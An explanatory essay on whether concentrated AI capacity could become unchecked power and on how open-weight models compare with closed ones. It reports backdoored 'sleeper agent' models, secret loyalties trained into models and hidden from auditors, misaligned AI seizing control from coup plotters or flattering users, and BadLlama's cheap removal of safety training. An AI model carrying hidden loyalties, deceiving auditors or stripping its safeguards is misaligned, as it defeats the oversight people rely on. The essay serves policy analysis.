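Running AI on a personal device doesn't guarantee these protections. Stanger warns that an AI agent on a laptop may still work under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise. Someone who runs downloaded weights on rented machines still depends on the company that owns the machines.

Hidden behaviour is hard to find even when a model's weights are published, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like written instructions. Testers mostly have to ask questions and study the answers. If a model gives a slanted answer to one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Deliberately hidden behaviour can be even harder to find. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to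 write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 in prompts would not have seen it.

Testers do better when they know what to look for. In early 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model to answer questions on subjects that China censors. It could do this because those subjects were well known. Open weights also let outsiders examine a model's internal activity and run as many tests as they can afford on a copy that the developer can't change.

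## Could concentrated AI capacity become power that cannot be checked?

If a provider abuses its position today, customers can leave, courts can fine it and governments can order it to stop. The catastrophic fear about concentration is that AI will give somebody so much power that none of these checks work any more. Concentration alone doesn't show that this will happen. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

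Writers on the subject describe two main ways that concentrated AI capacity could become power that cannot be checked. A small group could use AI to seize power, or people could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it. In both cases, the writers assume that power has so far depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate.

### The people who could refuse

A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers and taxpayers to pay for it all. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody designed this check on power, and that AI could remove it by doing the same jobs more obediently.

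Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI takes over the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ninety copies of one model would not replace the 90 independent checks, because they would probably all make the same choice. A model trained to refuse illegal orders might be more reliable than a frightened official, but whoever controls its training could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

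Real officials don't decide independently, and many have carried out terrible orders. A government's need for their cooperation has therefore been a weak check on its power, though it has limited how long a government could survive while ruining the people it relied on.

Taxes give citizens a similar hold over the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) compares a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison. Saudi Arabia and Oman have paid for extensive public services while allowing few political rights, so the paper overstates its case when it describes most people there and in Venezuela as living in abject poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.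 The comparison suggests that people who lose their economic leverage find it harder to win political rights, but not that they will necessarily become poor or lose the rights they have. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are only a partial guide to a state funded by AI profits.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, identify three ways in which AI could help a few people take control of a country.

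The simplest route to unchecked power is open loyalty, in which a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money. Once AI does enough of the work, the leader can ignore a court ruling or cancel an election without needing many people to cooperate.

A model's loyalty can also be hidden. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone intentionally gives a model, without disclosing it, to advance a particular actor's interests. Such loyalties range from taking one set action after a trigger, such as a coded phrase, to deciding independently when and how to help the actor. An AI developer could in principle sell such a model to an army and later use it to command the army's drones.

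Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and hide them from auditors who only ask questions and read the answers. They also mention a deployed frontier model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this is far less serious than a coup. They consider the threat manageable partly because a secret loyalty must benefit somebody in particular, which gives auditors something to look for.

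The third way is exclusive access. A group that has much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons before its opponents can respond.

Automated AI research would make hidden loyalties and exclusive access easier to achieve. Today, many researchers and engineers at an AI company see what goes into a major model, and any of them could object or alert the authorities. The company has an ordinary commercial reason to replace them with AI, because AI is cheaper and people may slow it down. Senior research directors, executives and perhaps a few government officials would probably keep their roles longest. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) summarises a workshop whose participants expected human oversight to decline as AI does more of this research. They also expected faster progress to make it harder for people to notice problems and intervene.

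A company with few employees would also be easier to take over. A government that seizes an AI company today needs its staff to keep working, but if the company were automated, the government might need only the data centres and the cooperation of a few executives. For a while, automation could instead lead companies to hire more researchers, because each one would be more productive. A company could also have thousands of automated researchers audit its work, but that decision would be up to the people the audits would restrain.

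Governments currently look better placed than companies to try to seize power. Anthropic, for example, complied with Washington's export control order in June 2026. Experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed in 2026 feared the reverse, that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. CFR notes that the heads of several AI companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, but attending a summit is much weaker evidence of power than making a company obey an order. Still, the balance could shift as governments come to depend on the companies. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), Amodei is deeply uncomfortable with how suddenly and accidentally power has concentrated in the industry.

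Power can be seized without military force. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar describes how an elite with vastly better AI could bypass elections and other institutions while leaving them in place. She doubts that checks and balances developed at human speed will automatically work at AI speed. If a court takes a year to rule on an emergency measure, a government that can draft and enforce a new one every day could impose hundreds more before the ruling.

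An AI-enabled seizure of power can succeed only if AI can replace most of the people it would otherwise require, the AI obeys illegal orders, and opponents lack the time or means to respond. Warning signs would include a company reserving its best models for a few insiders without recording how they use them, or armed AI systems taking orders from a single office. *Extreme power concentration* recommends requiring several parties to authorise consequential actions, and training models to follow the law as well as their operators' instructions. A government dismantling such safeguards would be another clear warning sign.

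Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a "warning shot". The dispute was over uses that the company had refused to allow. It shows that a supplier can refuse a government, as a soldier can, and that the government can penalize the supplier for refusing, but not that anyone planned to seize power.

### How people could lose influence without a plot

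Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve their members partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because societies need people's work. They say the second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

In the economy, companies that let AI make decisions undercut those that insist on human oversight. Wages, which make up about 60% of US national income, shrink as a share of the economy. Workers then have less to spend, so companies produce less for them and more for whoever has the money. This can happen faster if people expect automation, because few will spend years training for a job they think will disappear.

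A belief that ruins the community holding it has usually died out with that community. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, such a belief would no longer need healthy human followers to survive. AI could also quickly test many versions of a message and keep whichever is hardest to resist, leaving people less time to learn how to protect themselves.

Meanwhile, the state collects more of its revenue from AI companies, automates its police and army, and relies on AI to draft and interpret laws. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that every decision that bypasses people leaves them less able to judge the next one. People could keep their votes and official titles while automated processes make the real choices.

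Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state can shift the problem elsewhere when it tries to correct a harmful economy. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for that income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Companies made rich by AI can also pay for lobbying and advertising that weaken the rules on AI, which makes them richer still.

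Concentrated AI capacity could start to become unchecked power before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams let the AI's values replace their own, and the teams still outperform everyone else, important work could move away from what people want even though a person formally does it.

People might not notice for a long time that AI systems are gaining control of a country's wealth. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of that wealth without human review, and the wealth they direct grows by 15% a year while the rest grows by 5%. Their share is still below 10% after 25 years, but it is about half after 50. By then, the wealth that people direct has grown more than elevenfold, so they may see little reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment,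 AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence in each domain. The table pairs some of their measures with other possible causes.

| Domain | Possible sign of lost influence | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages fall as a share of income, and AI spends more money without supervision. | Monopoly profits, or owners who still set the AI's goals. |
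| Culture | AI produces most of what people read and watch, and more people form close relationships with it. | People may like the results and remain free to choose otherwise. |
| State | Laws become harder to understand, AI does more legal and police work, and elections change policy less. | Long laws and political deadlock, both of which are older than AI. |

A more direct test would be whether people can still reverse decisions about how AI is used. If voters elect a government that promises to limit AI in hiring, and hiring doesn't change, that would be more worrying than any figure for AI's share of the economy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice they were losing control of military systems until they had already given up their authority, and suggests tracking human control over long periods.

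Kulveit and colleagues also start from a disputable assumption, that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Critics reply that rich and average Americans want the same policy on most questions. If Gilens and Page are right, many people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and the institutions that would have to resist further losses are already weak.

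### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could end wages but argues that this would not disempower all of humanity, because the income would go to the people who own AI and other capital. Even if AI systems could earn money for themselves, governments could tax it heavily. The likely result is extreme inequality between humans, unless AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its operators don't want. The post also questions why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. Its rough guess is that such an outcome is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

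This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose influence to machines. It is much less comforting for people who live on a wage, since losing influence to a few thousand owners instead is not obviously better.

The same post then gives a more convincing version of the theory. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several regions, and hundreds more build products from their models. Their AI flatters users and spends some resources on pointless aims of its own, but it doesn't try to seize power. People who tolerate this get ahead of their competitors and adopt beliefs that justify it. Cautious people use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. This scenario requires AI to remain somewhat misaligned for years, even though millions of AI systems could be working on that problem. The post describes this as unlikely, but not impossible.

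It also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern better. But if people give up the ability to reclaim those decisions, they have to be right about the AI's alignment in advance, because they may not be able to correct a mistake later.

### What could stop either route

Rivalry is probably the best protection against a coup. A group with slightly better AI than its opponents can't easily overpower them, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists the possibility that power stays distributed by default as one of the main arguments against working on the problem. But a small lead could grow. If one company automated its research three months before its rivals and then progressed ten times as fast, it would make 30 months' worth of progress before they began to catch up, though a shortage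 of compute for experiments might prevent this. Rivalry between companies wouldn't restrain a government that could give orders to all of them.

In the gradual route, competition does harm because a company that keeps people in charge for society's sake loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so risks falling behind its neighbours. *Extreme power concentration* notes that automation shifts power from workers to owners even when many AI developers compete.

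Physical limits would slow both routes. AI can plan an arrest, but someone or something has to carry it out. Armed robots need factories, fuel and repairs, and data centres need electricity. As long as people provide these, they can refuse to. Law also helps, for example by requiring a human judge or officer to approve certain decisions, but only if there are still people who can enforce it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that holds the process back, such as workers striking, voters organising, and countries adopting technology at different speeds. A country that moved slowly would also let others see what they had lost. Jedlička still doesn't expect a calm transition, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

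*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, and suggests leaving much of the work until later. This is reasonable if people remain able to respond, but the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that they will become less able to as they lose influence.

Plotters might also lose control of their own AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the use of force and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. This risk should deter careful plotters, but overconfident ones might go ahead and leave everyone, including themselves, worse off.

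### What openness changes

Open models make it harder for any group to keep exclusive access to capable AI. If opponents of a coup can run models nearly as good as the plotters', they can use them to look for weaknesses in government software, analyse leaked documents and organise resistance. The benefit depends on how far open models trail the best private ones. A gap of a few months may not matter much in ordinary times, but it could be decisive if AI research suddenly sped up.

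Outsiders can also search published weights for secret loyalties. But plotters would be unlikely to publish the model they intended to use, and an army might run a different version from the one outsiders had checked. Mandatory disclosure by AI companies may protect against a seizure of power better than published weights do. The companies would have to report what their internal models can do, who may use them and how much of the research AI performs.

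Releasing a model's weights prevents the provider from abusing its control over access, but also prevents it from blocking uses it objects to. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it controlled access to Claude. A government that downloads an open-weight model can use it for surveillance without anyone's permission, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

Open models offer less protection against gradual disempowerment. An employer can replace staff with a free model as easily as with an expensive one, and the lower price gives more employers a reason to do it. If thousands of business owners each run their own AI, no single company controls the economy, but most people may still lose their wages and the influence that came with them. *Extreme power concentration* notes that running open-weight models at scale still depends on concentrated hardware. Training their successors does too.

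Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests in negotiations and politics. An open-weight model would suit this role because no provider could secretly change its instructions. But if nobody needs a person's work, taxes or military service, even an excellent delegate has little to bargain with, unless that person owns a share of what AI produces or has a vote that still counts.

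## Do open models spread capacity in practice?

People who want a model that no provider can change or withdraw need a copy of its weights. The licence and what the developer publishes alongside the weights determine what else they can do with the model. Downloadable models spread capacity only if they are good enough, people can run them, and somebody keeps releasing new ones.

### Degrees of openness

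In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard University, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Lambert helped build OLMo, an open-source model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In the table, each row after the first adds to the one above it.

| What the developer provides | What users can do | What they still can't do |
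|---|---|---|
| A service only | Ask questions, and adapt the model as far as the provider allows | Keep a version that the provider retires, or examine the model's internal activity |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Run the model, stay on one version, adapt it and examine it, within the licence's conditions | Build any business they like on it |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Sell the model or pass on changed versions | See how the developer trained it |
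| Training code | Study the method and apply it to other data | Check what the model learned from |
| Training data | Search the data for errors and bias, and reproduce the model | Retrain it without enough compute |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written an influential definition of open-source AI. Smith, Patel and colleagues explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that the definition requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers must also publish "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but they don't have to publish the data.

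Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to overstate the problem. Models released with their training data, such as OLMo, usually get much less use. Most people who rely on open models can therefore run and adapt them, but can't reproduce them or check what data they were trained on.

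Licences differ too, and permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a model. But under the licences for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue. Users without suitable machines of their own benefit from open weights mainly because several hosting companies can offer the same model, so a developer that can refuse or charge the biggest hosts can limit their choice. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of these conditions.

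A permissive licence also doesn't give people the means to do what it allows. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, give the example of a model that anyone may modify but few can, because retraining it takes too much computing power. They call this a "failure of openness", and argue that assessments of openness should consider who will use a model and under what conditions, as well as what its developer publishes.

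### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

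The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model, and then drops. If open developers set a new record every 60 days and were 64 days behind each time, the average lag would be 94 days (64 + 60/2). Figures measured on release day therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

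Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the leading models on its capabilities index. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a 5-point gap on the same index on 1 September. On another index, it found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

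OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, twice as long as the average lag. The gap between open and closed models can look different in months than in points, partly because the lag in months, at least as Raschka measures it, counts back to the first closed model that equalled or beat the open one. This lag doesn't include how much better the closed model was, so it can make open models look closer than they are.

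A single release can also change how far open models lag. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses different tests, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1, one month later.

This makes trends easy to misread. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through the lags on one benchmark and projected that they would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The post warned that a single benchmark might mislead, and repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

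### What the averages hide

Mozilla's September comparison shows how much the gap depends on the task. Most of these results come from the models' own developers, and Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Building website interfaces, judged by developers in blind votes | Kimi K3 came first | All ranked lower |
| Working in a computer terminal | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
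| Resolving real software problems | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Professional work, graded by experts | Kimi K3: 92 Elo points behind | Claude Fable 5 |
| Finding several facts in a text of a million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |

Elo points, which come from chess, convert into the chance of winning a direct comparison. A lead of 92 points means that Fable 5's work would win about

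$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-92/400}}\approx 63\%$$

of the time. A customer might accept that difference for a lower price. Few would accept a model that misses more than half of what it should find in a long document.

Closed models also have an advantage on long tasks. Evaluators often measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}\approx 1.74$ times as long, so if a closed model's limit is 12 hours, an open one's is about 7. At these rates open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Doubleword's example is a reason to be cautious about such projections.

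Open models lag further behind closed models on tests that their developers can't have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work. Some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly.

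Open models' lag in cybersecurity is also above average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and found a lag of about 7 months on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that an earlier open model, tested that summer, was 4 months behind on individual skills and nearly 7 on long simulated attacks, though the institute considers the second figure weaker evidence.

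Closed developers may keep their lead in some areas. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests they could do this by training models directly on user feedback. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines sees much less of that feedback. Lambert expects companies to increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, where a few months' lag hardly matters once a model can do the job.

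These figures describe the best open models, which few people can run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of its index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year, which would let a school with one good computer run roughly the equivalent of last year's best AI.

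### Who uses open models?

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). More developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%). Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages apply only to developers who already use AI models.

Mozilla reports that 51% of 954 professional developers had put open models into production, compared with 63% for closed models. A sample of that size gives each figure a margin of error of about three points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap.

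Mozilla blames a lack of good software and support, and rules out a lack of money because large companies were barely more likely than small ones to put open models into production. Its own data are less clear. Developers most often reported problems with the cost of infrastructure or computing power (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. But people who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those who still used them, and mentioned operational problems more often, which suggests that the work of running a model drives people away more than the cost does.

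The survey counts a developer who tried an open model on a laptop the same as one who built a company on it. Traffic data instead measure how much models are used. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, and an open model led OpenRouter's monthly ranking by number of requests for the first time. Eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models that month, measured by tokens, had open weights.

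OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and switch between them, which probably favours cheap open models. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which makes open models look less popular. These gaps help explain how open models can lead on OpenRouter even though Menlo Ventures attributes 88% of American companies' API use to three closed providers.

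According to Mozilla, open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Closed models therefore earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use (96/67 divided by 4/33). Open models' lower prices explain part of this, and people may also save closed models for more valuable work.

Having many open models to choose from hasn't led to equally varied use. Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated" in a few of them.

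### Speech models for te reo Māori

Some of the best examples of local capacity involve small models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Mozilla points out that the language has almost no commercial market, so an outside company would have little reason to serve its speakers well. The broadcaster can decide what the models are for and keep improving them whether or not anyone profits.

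This is also local AI in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' sense, because the models learn from people who know something that outsiders don't. Yet the project isn't fully open, because under its licence the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. If the broadcaster published them for any use, a large company could train a rival product on them, and the speakers would lose their say in how others use their voices. The community keeps control of its capacity by withholding data that the fullest form of openness would require it to publish.

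Paris and Rismani describe a fictional case in which an organisation releases the weights, code and data of a model for a minority's dialect under a licence that lets anyone change it. The speakers may still gain little. They may not know that they are allowed to change the model, or may lack the money and skills to do so. If somebody else owns the training data, the speakers may be unable to remove their own contributions. Local institutions that adapt the model once may then need the original organisation's help to keep it working.

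The Māori broadcaster built its own model and already had recordings, technical skills and a purpose, whereas the speakers in the fictional case receive a finished model. A speech model is also much cheaper to build than a frontier model. A small community wanting a general-purpose assistant in its own language would almost certainly have to start from somebody else's weights.

### Reliance on Chinese models

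Those weights would probably be Chinese, since seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten came from China. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that American companies were coming to depend on such models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

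The companies the committees investigated use Chinese models heavily. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb's adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had not paid the developers.

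The same evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, so Alibaba can't switch them off or raise their price. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. That is a much smaller problem than replacing thousands of radio masts. But DoorDash has a reason to play down its dependence, and a company with fewer engineers might take longer.

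The chairmen's concern about hidden use is more convincing. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own-brand model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Customers who don't know where a model came from can't judge the risk of using it, or notice that two of their suppliers depend on the same model.

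*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a programme to build American open-weight models. The bill of materials would help buyers even if they had no concerns about China, but a ban would reduce their choice unless other models replaced the Chinese ones.

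Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the committees' inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper, so their comments are close to an official reply. The warning about costs is plausible, since the chairmen themselves accept that no American developer matched the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

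The chairmen also cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, some of the capability of open models comes from the closed models they compete with. If closed developers stopped the copying, the gap between open and closed models might widen.

China is considering limits of its own. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls that cover 23 AI technologies. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), the core technology of a large model would go on the restricted list if the model met any one of several conditions:

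- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit in China's draft controls, and DeepSeek V4-Pro ranks in the top ten. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the controls would not cover the published versions of either model. Nor would they restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes this distinction between transferring a technology and giving access to it. For an unpublished model above the thresholds, the rules would make it easier for a foreign company to rent the model than to run its own copy.

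The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The exemption covers technology that is already public, so it protects past releases more clearly than future ones. A developer might need permission to publish its next large model. The draft hasn't stopped such releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly three weeks after the draft appeared.

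### If the releases stopped

Companies that had already downloaded Chinese models could keep using them, but their copies would fall behind. If no better open model appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from three months to fifteen within a year.

Other open models would limit the damage if Chinese ones became unavailable. On 1 December 2026, eleven days after the House report, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On that measure, losing every Chinese model would set the open frontier back by about three months. Raschka's index doesn't measure price or size, so the loss could be larger for companies that chose Chinese models for their low price or small size.

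Prices could also rise with fewer suppliers. Mozilla records that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first such increase for an open model. DeepSeek publishes its models under the permissive MIT licence, so its customers could look for a cheaper host or run the model themselves. A closed provider's customers would have to pay the higher price or change models.

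### Who gains from giving models away?

Companies that publish expensive models for free usually expect to benefit in some other way. One common reason Lambert lists is that big companies want the products that complement their own to be cheap. Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for a task that requires both a model and chips. The chip maker can charge at most $40 if the model costs $60, but up to $100 if the model is free. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips and software.

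Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that Moonshot has a different reason for publishing Kimi K3. Publishing lets the model run on far more computers than Moonshot can provide, which helps the company compete with larger American ones.

Smith and colleagues report a broader criticism that companies can use selective openness to strengthen their position without giving up control. Outsiders improve a company's software for free, learn its tools and build products that fit them. The owner of a popular platform can then influence how everyone else designs models. In this view, a company that publishes weights but keeps its data and much of its computing power to itself gains a reputation for openness while others remain dependent on it.

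The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who propose a similar plan for whole countries, combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence that some people in China want foreigners to become dependent on Chinese technology, but not that the plan is working. DoorDash's account suggests that it could replace most of its Chinese models fairly easily.

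Defenders of openness can reply that a company's motives for releasing a model, whether generosity or a wish to sell more chips, don't limit what people do with it. The Māori broadcaster doesn't need a technology company to care about its language. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says organisations adopt open models partly because they can inspect them, change them and decide for themselves how to use them.

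This reply works well for models that people already have but is weak for the next model, because users can't make a developer publish it or keep the licence as generous. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, but the licence for GLM-5.3, two months later, requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion. A company that publishes its models to attract customers also has less reason to keep publishing once it has those customers.

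Open developers also need money. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so because it sells access to closed models. But if open models bring in only 4% of the revenue, funders need another reason to pay for new ones. Most of the potential funders are chip makers, cloud companies and governments. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Public funding removes the commercial motive, but new models then depend on a government continuing to pay for them.

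## Should the most capable models be kept closed?

Even if somebody keeps paying for open models, the most capable ones may be too dangerous to publish. A model that can find security flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who want to exploit them. Keeping it closed hinders the attackers, but it also lets the provider decide which defenders can use it.

### Why Anthropic held back a model

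On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

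Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to give them time to fix their systems before attackers got equally capable models. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but later criticised Anthropic's limits on AI research with Fable 5.

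The argument for restriction starts from a developer's ability to respond to mistakes after releasing a closed model. A provider that finds its safeguards too weak can strengthen them or switch the model off, as Anthropic did worldwide after the US export order in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

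People who download a model can remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models for less than $200. Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, which are AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anyone who had Fable 5's weights could run the model without the classifiers.

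A provider can also watch for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. The developer of an open model has no such record when people run the model on their own machines.

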